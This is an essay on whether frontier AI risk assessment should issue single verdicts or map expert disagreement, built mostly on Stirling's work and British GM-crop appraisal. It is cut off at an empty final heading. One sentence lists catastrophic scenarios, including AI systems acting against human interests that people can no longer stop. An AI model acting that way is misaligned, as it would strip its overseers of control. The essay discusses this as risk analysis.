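# Should frontier AI risk assessment deliver verdicts or map disagreement and uncertainty?

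## What separates a verdict from a map of disagreement

Frontier AI risk assessment means judging what serious harm the most capable current general-purpose AI models could contribute to, and how likely that harm is. AI developers, government institutes and panels of scientists all do it. Regulators have long done similar work for chemicals, nuclear reactors and new crops. As in those fields, the assessors have to decide whether to present one conclusion or several.

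A developer about to release a model could publish a single line, such as "the risk of catastrophic harm from this model is low", or it could show the same test results to four specialists and print what each concluded. The table below is an invented example of the second approach.

| Specialist | Conclusion | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist | Delay the release | People without training could carry out the model's laboratory advice |
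| Laboratory manager | Release | Such people lack practical skill, which the model cannot supply |
| Security researcher | Release to vetted customers only | Outsiders will break the model's safeguards within weeks |
| Economist | Release | A rival will soon offer an equally capable model, so delay would prevent little |

The single line gives the developer's opinion of the model, while the table shows what would have to be true for each conclusion to be right but gives no recommendation.

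### Advice and decision

Stirling, Leach and colleagues (2007), in *Empowering Designs*, use "appraisal" for the processes by which people gather and produce knowledge to inform a decision. The commitment is the decision itself, such as a licence, a ban, an investment or the release of a model. Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, made this distinction central to an influential article, *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"* (2008). The distinction matters because people easily confuse the two. A minister has to grant or refuse a licence, but that does not mean the scientists advising the minister must all make the same recommendation.

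A verdict presents one conclusion (a rating, a number or a recommendation) as what the evidence shows. A map sets out several defensible conclusions and ties each to its assumptions and values. Stirling calls a map "plural and conditional" advice, and it must be both. A list of eight opinions without their reasons is plural but not conditional, so readers can't tell which opinion to prefer in which circumstances. Adding that considerable uncertainty remains doesn't turn a verdict into a map, because the reader still has only one conclusion to act on.

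A verdict with published dissent falls between a plain verdict and a map of disagreement, because it gives one conclusion together with the reasons of named members or reviewers who disagree. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, works roughly this way. In *Keep it complex*, a comment article in *Nature*, Stirling (2010) cites the committee as a working example of plural and conditional advice, because its reports give members' contrasting recommendations and explain why they differ. The example is a little awkward because the members vote and the public gets one interest rate, with the dissent alongside. The members also make the decision themselves rather than advise on it, and they can change the rate at a later meeting, whereas nobody can recall an AI model once its files are free to download. Still, the committee is good evidence that experts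 can disagree in public and reach a decision on time.

### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Stirling uses a matrix to judge when a verdict is justified. One axis is how firm the basis for the probabilities is, and the other is how well people know, and agree on, the possible outcomes.

| | Outcomes known and agreed | Outcomes disputed or partly unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm basis for probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
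| **No firm basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

A road engineer faces *risk* in this narrow sense. Thousands of similar junctions exist, the police record every serious crash, and next year's traffic will look much like last year's. The engineer can multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the products to get an expected value, p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ and so on, where p is a probability and v is the size of a benefit or harm. Risk assessment and cost–benefit analysis suit these conditions, and can support a sound verdict on a roundabout. Stirling (2014), in *Towards innovation democracy?*, calls probabilistic tools very powerful where past experience is a reliable guide to the future, and gives urban transport and public health as examples.

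*Uncertainty* means that the possible outcomes are clear but their probabilities are not. Suppose a town is considering a flood barrier that costs £10 million and would prevent £500 million of damage if a great flood came during its lifetime. On expected value, the barrier is worth building if the probability of such a flood is above 10/500, or 2 per cent. Suppose also that hydrologists, using different models of a changing climate, put that probability anywhere from 0.5 to 5 per cent. One of them could publish a best estimate and a recommendation. The alternative is to report that the decision depends on whether the probability is above 2 per cent, and to explain which models give a higher figure and which a lower one. Suitable methods include interval analysis, which carries a range of values through the calculation, and sensitivity testing, which repeats the calculation with different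 inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. Analysts can also compare scenarios or apply a decision rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Many statisticians and philosophers reject this cell of the matrix. They argue that people can always form a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in, so a probability is always available. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, accepts that anyone can assign subjective probabilities, but argues that several different assignments may be equally reasonable, in which case no calculation yields a single objective total. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises a related argument by the philosopher Dominic Roser that decision-makers should use the best probabilities they have, however poor, which makes the line between risk and uncertainty irrelevant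 in practice. Roser has a point about decisions, because whether or not the town council builds, it acts as though the probability were on one side of 2 per cent. The argument is weaker for appraisal, because a council that sees only the hydrologist's best estimate of, say, 1.5 per cent will not learn that another respectable model would reverse the decision.

Under *ambiguity*, people disagree about which outcomes, options or values count, and they may still disagree after the events have happened. Much of the dispute over genetically modified crops is of this kind. Some people take "harm" to mean injury to health, while others mean the loss of wild plants, the ruin of small farmers or corporate control of seed. Regulators can also start from different questions, such as "is this safe?", "is this the safest option?" or "is this worse than what we have now?" An assessment's framing is the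 choice of question, options, comparisons and criteria it starts with, and two careful teams with the same data can reach opposite answers because they framed it differently. Stirling recommends two methods for ambiguity. These are scenario workshops, in which participants work through several possible futures, and multicriteria mapping, an interview method in which each participant scores and weights the options separately and nobody averages the results into one ranking.

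Stirling supports this recommendation with a theorem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. For example, suppose three advisers rank options A, B and C. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no overall winner. Stirling concludes that under ambiguity a "definitive" science-based decision is a contradiction in terms. That goes further than Arrow's theorem, which shows only that no method works for every set of rankings. Where advisers' rankings agree, or where all of them put the same option last, an ordinary vote will show the agreement, and the advisers can report it as a verdict without contradiction.

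*Ignorance* is the condition in which some possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed inert and harmless. The people who first approved them had not thought of damage to the ozone layer at all, which is different from thinking of it and setting its probability too low. No calculation can include an outcome that nobody has thought of, so the appropriate responses are habits of caution more than techniques. They include continuing to watch for effects, spreading investment over different technologies, and choosing the most easily reversed option among those that look about equally good. Surprises can also be welcome, as when the laser, for a long time a laboratory curiosity, turned out to be useful.

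Real cases mix the four conditions, as Stirling and colleagues concede, and Stirling adds in the 2012 article that how people regard a body of knowledge is inherently subjective. A developer may therefore classify a danger as risk where a critic classifies it as ignorance, and the matrix gives no procedure for settling which of them is right. Decision theorists also often use "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities, which Stirling calls "uncertainty". *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) follows the decision theorists' usage and keeps "uncertainty" for situations in which the outcomes are neither known nor knowable. From here on, the four words have Stirling's meanings.

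Catastrophic risk from frontier AI is the chance that such a model contributes to harm on the scale of a whole society or larger. The usual examples are a pandemic started with an engineered virus, cyberattacks that disable power or banking for a long time, and AI systems that act against human interests and that people can no longer stop. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can estimate its frequency by counting past cases. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts this with medicines, where the tests regulators require make harmful effects likely to show up often enough for ordinary statistics to work. For frontier AI, data are scarce and some of the relevant events may be ones that nobody can yet conceive. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also points to the lack of historical data, and to an imbalance of information in the field, but argues that tracing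 step by step how a hazard could lead to harm, and estimating the likelihood of each scenario, can reduce the uncertainty. Even then, the estimates depend heavily on how the harmful event is defined. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the same AI system can seem to have a low probability of causing harm under some definitions and a high probability under others.

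### Opening up and closing down

In Stirling's terms, assessors "close down" a question when they recommend only one course of action, or very few, and leave the framing that favoured it unexplored. They "open up" the question when they show how different courses come out best under different framings. Fuchs (2024), in *Unlocking participation*, a thesis on the governance of emerging technologies, stresses that Stirling distinguishes openness from breadth. Breadth concerns the issues, perspectives and options that assessors consider, while openness concerns what they report to decision-makers. Assessors can therefore consider a wide range of perspectives and still close down the question by reporting a single recommendation.

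Citizens, like experts, can close a question down rather than open it up, as a citizens' jury in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh showed in 2001. The state government had a plan, Vision 2020, for commercial farming with genetically modified crops as a key component. Nineteen jurors, most of them women and most from dalit or tribal communities, watched films about several possible futures for farming. They then questioned 13 expert witnesses, including representatives of the state government and of the seed company Monsanto. In their verdict, the jurors rejected the plan and opposed genetically modified crops. Officials in India and Britain called the process rigged and wanted the report withdrawn.

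Stirling and colleagues, some of whom were involved in the affair, defend the jury for opening a debate that had been closed to poor farmers. But they criticise the organisers for editing out dissent among the jurors to reach a single verdict, and say it would have been better to set out the different strands of argument. Both judgements can be true, because the jury's report gave a single verdict but still opened the wider debate by contradicting an official verdict that had stood alone. Two opposed verdicts give the public some of what a map of disagreement would, although readers still have to work out which assumptions explain the difference.

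Analysts can map disagreement through calculation alone, without involving citizens. If the hydrologists run the flood calculation at 0.5, 2 and 5 per cent and print all three answers, they have drawn a small map. Stirling, in *Illuminating neglected uncertainties*, wants such sensitivity tests to be one of the main ways researchers communicate findings, instead of material for a technical appendix. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* contains a similar case about AI. Someone estimating the probability that an AI system leads a user to self-harm can use the same data to report the upper end of the statistical range, to err on the side of caution, or the lower end, to avoid unnecessary regulation. An assessor who publishes only one end as "the risk" has made a choice of values on the reader's behalf. Publishing both ends, with the reason for preferring each, leaves that choice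 visible.

### The argument for maps and the argument for verdicts

*Keep it complex* is the shortest statement of the general case for maps. Its first objection to verdicts is that they can misrepresent the evidence. Individual reports often convey great confidence while the literature as a whole does not. For example, 63 studies of the social costs of energy could together justify almost any ranking of the technologies. Committees tend to produce a similar distortion because their members feel pressure to agree. Stirling, who had helped set standards for toxic substances, describes hours spent negotiating a single interpretation. He thinks it would often be more accurate, and possibly quicker, to accept the divergence and write down the reasons for it.

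Stirling's other objection to verdicts is political. A single "definitive" finding can help a government justify a decision or avoid blame for it, so it attracts manipulation. If advisers lay out the alternatives, the minister has to take responsibility for the choice. Dissenters also get a hearing, which matters because the early warnings about the ozone layer and the cattle disease BSE came from outside the formal risk assessments. Stirling acknowledges that maps do not remove the effects of group dynamics or power, and that examples of their use were few and sporadic in 2010. The evidence, much of which is one adviser's experience, makes the case plausible but does not show that decisions made from maps turn out better.

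The argument for verdicts is that somebody must eventually choose one option. A regulator has to decide whether to license a reactor, and a company has to decide whether to release a model. Stirling grants that "closing down", or narrowing the alternatives to one, has the practical merit of giving decision-makers a clear justification. Others think Stirling undervalues it. Fuchs cites Tempels and van den Belt, who complained in 2016 that critical social scientists had perfected questioning assumptions but neglected the harder job of bringing a debate to a timely end. Fuchs also discusses Van Mierlo, Beers and Hoes, who draw on the study of business innovation to argue that people need some closure to act at all, and that "opening up" is not good in itself.

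The reader matters too, and may have only an hour and no training in the subject. When Stirling and colleagues mapped specialists' views on genetically modified crops, civil servants told Stirling that results in that form would be "absolutely no use" in practical policy-making, though the minister concerned, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. Her response does not show that busy officials in general could work from a map. A badly made map could also let a minister pick whichever respectable opinion suits a decision already taken.

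The remaining argument for verdicts is that ministers are less able than experts to settle technical disputes. If eight experts disagree about how well a model's safeguards will hold, reporting their disagreement leaves a minister to judge which of them has the better evidence. This argument is persuasive for disputes about evidence but much weaker for disputes about how many deaths a benefit is worth, or whose livelihood should count, because a virologist has no more authority on those matters than an elected minister. A one-line rating usually contains both kinds of judgement, and a reader who sees only the rating cannot separate them.

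## Mapping views on genetically modified oilseed rape, 1998–99

In 1998, when Britain was in open conflict over genetically modified (GM) crops, Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer set out to learn why well-informed people disagreed about them so strongly. They asked leading figures from all sides to compare several ways of growing oilseed rape, a crop grown for its oil. The project was the first to use multicriteria mapping, the interview method that Stirling recommends for ambiguity. Mayer worked for GeneWatch UK, a non-governmental organisation concerned about genetic modification, and the multinational food company Unilever paid for the research.

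Stirling and Mayer (1999) published the results in an 80-page report, *Rethinking risk*. Stirling (2001) says in *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise* that the two researchers spent about six person-months on the project over fifteen months, and that a "Round Table" of groups with widely different views oversaw it. Twelve people took part, none of them as an ordinary member of the public. According to the University of Sussex's *Case studies*, they came from companies producing GM crops, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, university research institutes and environmental organisations.

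European regulators assessed each GM crop by itself to decide whether it was acceptable. In *Finding a Precautionary Approach to Technological Developments*, Stirling and Mayer (2002) criticised that system for leaving out suitable comparisons and many matters of public concern. They asked their own participants the wider question of how several farming systems compared, so a GM crop that passed every safety test could still rank last.

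### How multicriteria mapping works

The *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* (Coburn, Stirling and Bone, 2025) describes the current version of the method, which has the same basic steps as the oilseed rape study. An interview takes two to three hours, and scoring takes about half of that time.

Each interview started with six options that Stirling and Mayer had fixed so that they could compare participants: organic farming, integrated pest management (which combines several pest control methods to limit pesticide use), conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three policy frameworks. Participants could then add their own options, and together they added 18. These broadened the discussion, but nobody could compare them across interviews because each had its own definition.

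Next, participants choose their criteria, the considerations that make one option better or worse than another. Coburn and colleagues advise researchers not to supply a starting list, because it could bias the answers. The twelve participants defined 117 criteria, nearly ten each. In the current version, a participant can also set a principle, which makes an option either acceptable or unacceptable whatever its other merits. Someone who thought it wrong to move genes between species could rule out every GM option, even those that increased yields.

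Participants then score each option twice on each criterion, once under pessimistic assumptions and once under optimistic ones, and explain their assumptions. For example, GM rape might score high on yield if weeds stay vulnerable to the farmer's weedkiller, and low if they become resistant. The interviewer writes the reasons down next to the scores. Coburn and colleagues consider these notes at least as important as the scores, because without them nobody can tell what a score of 40 means.

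Participants then weight the criteria. A weight expresses how much the gap between the best and worst options on a criterion matters, not how important the subject is in general. A participant who cares far more about health than about cost could still give cost the larger weight if the options differ enormously in cost and hardly at all in their effects on health.

The computer then multiplies each score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the products:

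total for an option = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the option's score on a criterion, w is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. The computer runs the calculation once with the low scores and once with the high ones, which gives each option a range. The invented example below leaves out the ranges to keep the arithmetic simple. Two participants agree on all the scores, but the first gives yield a weight of 0.7 and the environment 0.3, while the second reverses those weights.

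| Option | Yield score | Environment score | First participant's total | Second participant's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 80 | 40 | 68 | 52 |
| Organic | 40 | 80 | 52 | 68 |

The first participant prefers GM by 68 to 52, and the second prefers organic by the same margin. Averaging their totals gives each option 60, a tie that reflects neither participant's opinion.

An average also depends on how many people with each view the researchers happen to interview. If a third participant shares the first one's weights, GM has the higher average, about 63 to 57, even though nobody has offered a new fact or argument. On a map, the third participant only repeats a view already there. Coburn and colleagues list other decisions that averaging requires, such as whether to give more weight to people with better knowledge, or less to people with a financial interest. Counting everyone equally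 is one option, and others would probably produce different rankings.

The arithmetic comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, whose users normally combine the participants' figures into one ranking. Stirling and Mayer did not combine them. They varied each participant's weights to see how the totals changed, and the participants considered the results before settling on final values.

### What the participants agreed and disagreed about

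The published map shows ten viewpoints in four groups: academic scientists, government advisers, public interest organisations and industry. Each viewpoint has its own chart, with a bar for each of the six fixed options. Each bar runs from the option's result under pessimistic assumptions on the left to its result under optimistic assumptions on the right.

Across a wide range of perspectives, participants rated organic farming clearly better for the environment than any of the GM options. It also tended to rank highest on all the criteria combined, though participants disagreed more about this. Stirling rightly points out that a regulator who asks only whether a GM crop is acceptable could never reach such a finding. But a regulator considering an application for a GM seed can only grant or refuse it, and cannot order farmers to go organic. The finding was more useful to the ministers who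 decide on farm subsidies and agricultural research.

The participants also compared voluntary controls on GM crops with statutory ones. Only the government advisers preferred voluntary controls, which were government policy at the time. If ministers had asked those advisers for a single recommendation, they would probably have heard that their policy was right, and they would not have learned that academics, industry and campaigners all leaned towards statutory controls.

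Stirling argues that this kind of agreement deserves extra confidence because the interviews were designed to bring out differences and nobody was under pressure to reach a consensus. The argument is sound on that point, since a committee that talks for two days may agree out of fatigue, and people interviewed one at a time cannot. But interviewing people separately does not correct for how they were chosen, and the ten charts were divided among four groups, so "the government advisers" were only a few people.

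Some of the opposition between the camps also looked less absolute once participants had to give both a low and a high score. Suppose the first participant in the invented example gives GM rape a yield score of 80 at best but only 55 if weeds become resistant. The total for GM then runs from 50.5 to 68. If organic stays at 52, this supporter of GM crops has conceded that organic farming could turn out slightly better. The real participants made similar concessions. Organic farming did as well as any GM option on the chart of one participant from the biotechnology industry. One opponent of GM crops accepted that some GM options at their best might match some of the alternatives at their worst. Neither would have had much reason to volunteer this in a public debate.

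Nearly all participants, on all sides, favoured a mixture of farming methods over reliance on a single one, so that an unpleasant surprise with one method would not affect the whole country's crop. People can agree on this even if they disagree about which method is best.

The real participants disagreed mainly over which issues to include, how to define them, and how to measure whether an option performed well. They also differed in their weights and in their views of the technical uncertainties. The invented example is misleading because its two participants differ only in their weights. A sensitivity test that varies the weights in one official assessment would miss most of what divided the real participants, because the assessment never included their criteria. Every participant, including those from government and industry, had at least one criterion that existing regulation did not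 cover.

Mayer and Stirling drew a general lesson from this in a 2004 article for the journal *EMBO reports*, reprinted by the website GMWatch as *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*. Burke had argued that campaigners and newspapers misled the public about GM crops. Mayer and Stirling replied that the public was asking different questions from the regulators, and that "those who choose the questions determine the answers". One such question is whether to assume, as risk assessors normally do, that farmers will follow the rules for growing a GM crop.

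Stirling and Mayer's best example is a set of large British field trials whose first results appeared in 2003. Researchers compared wildlife in fields of GM crops that tolerate weedkiller with wildlife in fields of conventional varieties. GM oilseed rape and beet were significantly worse for wildlife, and GM maize was better. Some scientists objected that the trials should have compared the GM crops with plants conventionally bred to tolerate weedkiller, which would have shown whether genetic modification itself made any difference. Stirling and Mayer regard both comparisons as legitimate. A minister who wants to know what will happen to farmland birds if farmers adopt the crop needs the first, while someone who wants to know whether genetic modification is a special hazard needs the second. More measurements in the same fields would not show which question the minister ought to ask.

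Scientists differ among themselves in similar ways. Molecular biologists tend to be more confident than ecologists that they can predict a GM plant's hazards from the parent plant and the added genes, and Stirling and Mayer see no reason to let either discipline judge how much its own knowledge should count. Citing their own interviews, they also observe that scientific advisory committees usually emphasise what their members have in common, even though they hold radically different views about which issues to include and which matter most. If this holds for committees in general, a unanimous report is weak evidence that the members would have reached the same conclusion separately.

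### The choice of participants

The method aims to cover what Coburn and colleagues call an "envelope" of views, with each seriously held position represented by at least one person who can explain it. One well-informed organic farmer may be enough, because a second would mostly repeat the first. The twelve participants cannot represent British opinion, and Coburn and colleagues say that the method does not aim for a representative sample. They also say that mapping studies almost always have too few participants for statistical analysis.

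This answer is good for some uses of the study and poor for others. One interview can show that a competent person holds a certain view and why, but not how common the view is among such people. The statement that organic farming "tended" to do best across the perspectives is partly about how common a view is, so it depends on who was interviewed in a way that any one participant's reasons do not.

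The envelope also has to be complete, which depends on the researchers' choices. Coburn and colleagues think the choice of options and participants affects the results more than anything else does, in mapping as in any other method. They recommend asking early participants who is missing from the list, and asking the research team which excluded option is the most obvious. For sensitive subjects, they also suggest an outside panel to oversee the design. The oilseed rape study had such a panel, and a food company and a critic of genetic modification both worked on the project, which made it harder for either side to arrange the result. Still, half of the six fixed options involved GM crops. A different team might have fixed one GM option and five kinds of conventional and organic farming, and readers would have learned less from the charts about how to regulate GM crops and more about the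 alternatives.

A single official assessment has the same weakness, since somebody chooses the committee and writes its terms of reference. But a reader of a map can see that, say, no beekeeper took part, and can ask a beekeeper, whereas a one-line recommendation doesn't show who was missing or what they would have changed.

The study deliberately left out ordinary citizens, and Stirling lists this among its limitations, along with the small amount of discussion between participants. Wakeford (2001), in *A selection of methods used in deliberative and inclusionary processes*, says that multicriteria mapping is not in itself a method of public participation, but values it for making the assumptions behind expert analysis visible. *Deliberative Mapping*, by Burgess, Stirling and colleagues, describes a later version in which citizens and specialists appraise the same options in the same way.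 Researchers used it in the London borough of Camden, where four panels of twelve residents spent several weeks on the national shortage of kidneys for transplant. This version answers the objection about citizens, but takes much longer than an afternoon's interview.

### How far to trust the numbers

A total of 68 looks more exact than it is, because it rests on a participant's impression that GM oilseed rape deserves 80 for yield, when 75 would have seemed just as reasonable. Coburn and colleagues reply that numbers should be the "servant rather than the master", and that the purpose is to explore how the choice changes with the point of view. The two scores help, since a bar from 50 to 68 shows a range instead of one exact figure. It also helps that the interview isn't finished until the participant accepts the final chart as a fair picture of their opinion.

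There is also a technical problem, which the chart may not reveal. The current software rescales the scores before weighting them, so that participants can use any scale they like:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

Rescaling gives 0 to the lowest-scoring option on each criterion and 1 to the highest, so adding a bad option can change the order of the others. If the weights for the scores in the table are instead 0.55 for yield and 0.45 for the environment, GM has a rescaled total of 0.55 and organic 0.45. The participant then adds a third option, leaving the field to grow wild, and gives it 0 for yield and 60 for the environment. The yield scores now run from 0 to 80, so organic's 40 becomes 0.5 instead of 0, and its total rises to 0.725. GM stays at 0.55, so organic is now ahead of it, although the wild field itself comes last.

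The definition of a weight resolves this in principle. The gap between the best and worst yields has doubled, so the participant ought to double the weight of yield relative to the environment, and GM then leads again by 0.71 to 0.65. Coburn and colleagues rely on participants to look at the chart and correct anything that seems wrong. A careful participant will, but one who is tired after two hours may accept whatever the screen shows. The STEPS Centre, a research centre Stirling co-directed, similarly warns that quick, superficial use of the software for its numerical results can mislead.

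Participants can also cheat. For example, a seed company's representative could give organic farming 0 on every criterion. Coburn and colleagues tell interviewers to let participants do this, ask for their reasons, and record any suspicion separately after the interview. That would be reckless if the researchers averaged the scores, because one extreme participant could change the whole ranking. On a map, the exaggeration affects only that participant's chart, where readers can compare the score of 0 with the reasons given for it.

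A deeper objection is that multiplying scores by weights and adding them up assumes that a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another. Some people reject that assumption where nature or human life is concerned. In the oilseed rape study, participants could express such objections only outside the calculation, for instance by excluding an option. Coburn and colleagues defend absolute principles as rational and compare them with the order of words in a dictionary, where no later letter can make up for an earlier one. The software now marks an option that breaks a principle as ruled out. This records the objection faithfully, but it doesn't show a minister how to weigh one person's absolute refusal against another person's score of 68.

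### Whether officials could use the result

The researchers presented their results to the most senior minister responsible for the issue, according to the University of Sussex. The story that the minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed the results and civil servants dismissed them should carry little weight in the argument over maps. It comes from Stirling, who developed the method, and he published it about a decade after the event and five years after Mowlam's death. Nearer the time, Stirling and Mayer (2001), in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, called the study a pilot and claimed only "modest insights" for policy.

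The civil servants had a point if they were thinking of licences, which the regulatory system was built around. Someone who has to approve or refuse one variety of GM rape next month gets little help from ten charts about farming systems. The charts were more useful for decisions that the system did not require anyone to assess. For example, officials had to advise on whether controls should be voluntary or statutory, and the charts supported a fairly clear answer, which contradicted government policy.

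Later studies have also produced clear answers. The Camden panels and the specialists who worked alongside them found some policies on kidney transplants clearly preferable to others, despite wide disagreement. When researchers at the University of East Anglia mapped options for dealing with climate change in 2012, schemes to engineer the climate consistently did worse than ways of reducing emissions, such as renewable energy. Both summaries come from the University of Sussex, which promotes the method, so they are probably among its better results. But they show that researchers can report a firm conclusion without averaging when the participants' charts show the same pattern.

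The method's developers also accept that policy-makers will want to know the "bottom line". Coburn and colleagues now describe how to draw a "merit order", a single chart of how the options compare across all participants. Analysts can then split the chart by nationality or profession to see which groups differ from the overall order. In one European study the order was fairly similar across countries, except that Greek participants rated an option called "protected market" much higher than German, Spanish or British participants did. An official could act on the overall order and use the split chart to see where to expect disagreement.

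## Britain's 2003 review of the science of genetically modified crops

In May 2002 the British government announced a national "dialogue" on GM crops. At the time, no GM crop had all the approvals needed to be grown commercially in Britain. The environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, later described the exercise to Parliament (Hansard, 2004). It had three strands: a review of the science, a study of costs and benefits by the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit, and a public debate called "GM Nation?". Stirling, who had mapped views on oilseed rape a few years earlier, joined the science panel.

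The economic study found that the GM crops then available offered British farmers only small benefits, though later ones might offer more. The public debate included between 400 and 700 meetings, according to the Open University, and people sent in about 37,000 feedback forms. Participants were generally uneasy about GM food, and few wanted GM crops to be grown commercially soon.

One MP told Beckett that the debate showed 90 per cent of the public to be against growing GM crops. She replied that the debate was meant to explore the range of public concerns and was never a referendum. A survey by the polling company MORI just after the debate found 36 per cent opposed to GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). That figure is about eating GM food rather than growing GM crops, but the gap suggests that people who went to meetings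 and filled in forms were more hostile than the rest of the country. The organisers had partly foreseen this and also ran ten small groups for people with no significant involvement in the controversy, who were more open-minded but still very cautious.

### How the science panel reported

*The GM Science Review* (Dalton, 2003) listed 26 panel members, including the chair, David King, who was the government's chief scientific adviser, and the deputy chair, Howard Dalton. Most were academic biologists. Monsanto and Syngenta, which both sold GM seed, each had one scientist on the panel, as did the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds and an organic farming research centre. Another member was an ethicist and priest. The panel held open meetings in London, Edinburgh, Belfast and Aberystwyth, and took many of its topics from concerns the public had raised. Its first report, in July 2003, ran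 to about 300 pages and covered 17 topics and 600 scientific papers, according to BioWorld.

The panel asked the same six questions about each topic:

- What is the range of views, and how good is the evidence?
- Is there general scientific agreement?
- Is the issue unique to GM crops?
- Are there gaps or uncertainties, and do they matter?
- What developments are likely?
- Where scientists recognise an uncertainty, what could be done about it?

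The panel was much more confident in some answers than in others. It reported no verifiable ill effects from seven years of extensive consumption of GM food and judged the food risk from crops already on the market to be very low, but warned that future GM crops might be harder to manage. It thought GM plants were very unlikely to invade the countryside. It said there was too little information to predict how crops that tolerate weedkiller would affect farmland wildlife in the long term.

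The panel found no scientific case for ruling out all GM crops, but it gave no blanket approval either, so its report was described as "neither a red nor a green light". The panel recommended judging crops case by case, which regulators were already doing.

The review was only part of a map by the definition used so far. A minister could see where the science was strong and where it was weak, but not what the Monsanto scientist and the RSPB scientist would each have done about the weak parts, or why. The panel also largely kept the regulators' framing. It examined GM crops and their effects, whereas the participants in Stirling and Mayer's interviews had compared whole farming systems.

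Some readers still treated the review as a verdict. The Times Higher Education editorial *Many shades of grey in public picture of GM* (2003) said the question of whether GM food is safe had been answered, "and the answer is yes". That is a fair summary of the panel's view of products already on sale, but it omits the warning about future ones. The anti-GM campaigner Mae-Wan Ho complained in *GM Science Review Deeply Flawed* that topic after topic ended with a reassuring statement of general agreement. The second of the six questions does invite such a statement, and a hurried reader will probably remember it better than the list of gaps.

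### Supporters and critics on one panel

Stirling has argued that this way of reporting made it easier for supporters and critics of GM crops to work together. This is plausible, because a member who thinks a gap in knowledge is important can get it into the report without persuading the rest of the panel to oppose the technology.

Members' recollections give the claim some support. In the Open University's *GM*, a set of recorded interviews, Mark Avery of the RSPB calls the reports fair and says the panel argued a lot. Simon Bright, who had worked for Syngenta, remembers members contradicting each other, after which King would detect "areas of convergence". Bright was praising King as chairman, though, and a good chairman might have done as well with a different kind of report. But another member, Carlo Leifert, an organic farming specialist at Newcastle University, resigned about a month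 before publication and told Times Higher Education that the review was producing a message that there was "nothing to worry about in GM".

A more serious problem came up at the panel's meeting on 24 June 2003. Stirling had told King that a senior figure in British GM regulation had tried to get Stirling removed from an advisory body at a major research funder, because Stirling was taking a critical position on the panel. In The Independent's *The GM plot*, Stirling said the person had secretly approached a senior official at the funder and disparaged Stirling's research. King put the matter in the minutes, which the campaign website GMWatch copied in *Another Science Review Panelist complains of pressure and intimidation*. According to the minutes, King deplored such conduct "if this was the case", and the panel agreed. The minutes don't name the person, who was not a panel member, or independently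 confirm Stirling's account.

If the account is right, it shows one difficulty with publishing disagreement. A report can set out divergent views only if people are willing to express them in front of colleagues, some of whom may influence their grants. Anonymity would protect dissenters but would also stop readers from checking their expertise and interests. King tried to address the pressure by making it public, but the minutes came out a few days after the report. In Times Higher Education's *Leifert walkout is 'premature'*, Peter Melchett of the Soil Association, which promotes organic farming, called the government's response extremely complacent.

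### The farm-scale evaluations

While the panel was meeting, ecologists were finishing field trials on the topic where the panel found too little information. Stirling and Mayer later used these trials to show how much the choice of comparison matters. The trials tested GM beet, maize and oilseed rape, which could survive weedkillers that kill almost every other plant. Farmers can spray such crops after they have come up, killing weeds that earlier spraying missed. Tony Gilland, in *GM crop trials*, recalls that regulators had considered only the plants themselves until the conservation agency English Nature pointed out that nobody had considered how farmers would manage weeds with them. In 1998 the government agreed to study this.

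Geoff Squire, one of the scientists, describes the design in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*. The researchers split each field in two, sowed a GM variety on one half and a conventional variety on the other, and counted weeds, seeds, insects and other small animals. Both halves had the same weather and much the same soil, so comparing them removed most of the effect of differences between farms, such as a wet one in Devon and a dry one in Norfolk.

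Results from one field could still be misleading, so the team calculated that it needed 60 to 75 fields for each crop. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of fields, so an average over 64 fields is about eight times as precise as a result from one. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning* reports a final total of 266 fields.

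| Crop | Fields | Wildlife in the GM half, compared with the conventional half | Government decision, March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 66 | Fewer weeds and weed seeds, fewer bees and butterflies | Oppose commercial growing |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | Fewer weeds and weed seeds, fewer butterflies | Oppose commercial growing |
| Maize | 68 | More weeds and weed seeds, more bees and butterflies at some times of year | Approve, with conditions |
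| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | Fewer broad-leaved weeds, more grass weeds | None (results came in 2005) |

Squire explains why maize differed. Farmers spray conventional beet and rape mostly around sowing time, so weeds that come up later survive and drop seed, which feeds insects and birds. The GM system killed those later weeds. In conventional maize, farmers used atrazine and related weedkillers, which killed more weeds than the GM system did. Firbank (2006) reports that fields still held fewer weed seeds two years after GM spring rape, although most of the difference after beet had gone by then.

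The weedkillers and their timing caused these effects. The government's Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE) expected similar results from any crop that tolerated the same weedkillers, including conventionally bred ones. The differences between crops were also larger than those between GM and conventional varieties. Spring rape, whether GM or conventional, had at least five times as many bumblebees as beet or maize. In beet, the researchers were often comparing counts of two or three bees per field.

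### From field results to decisions

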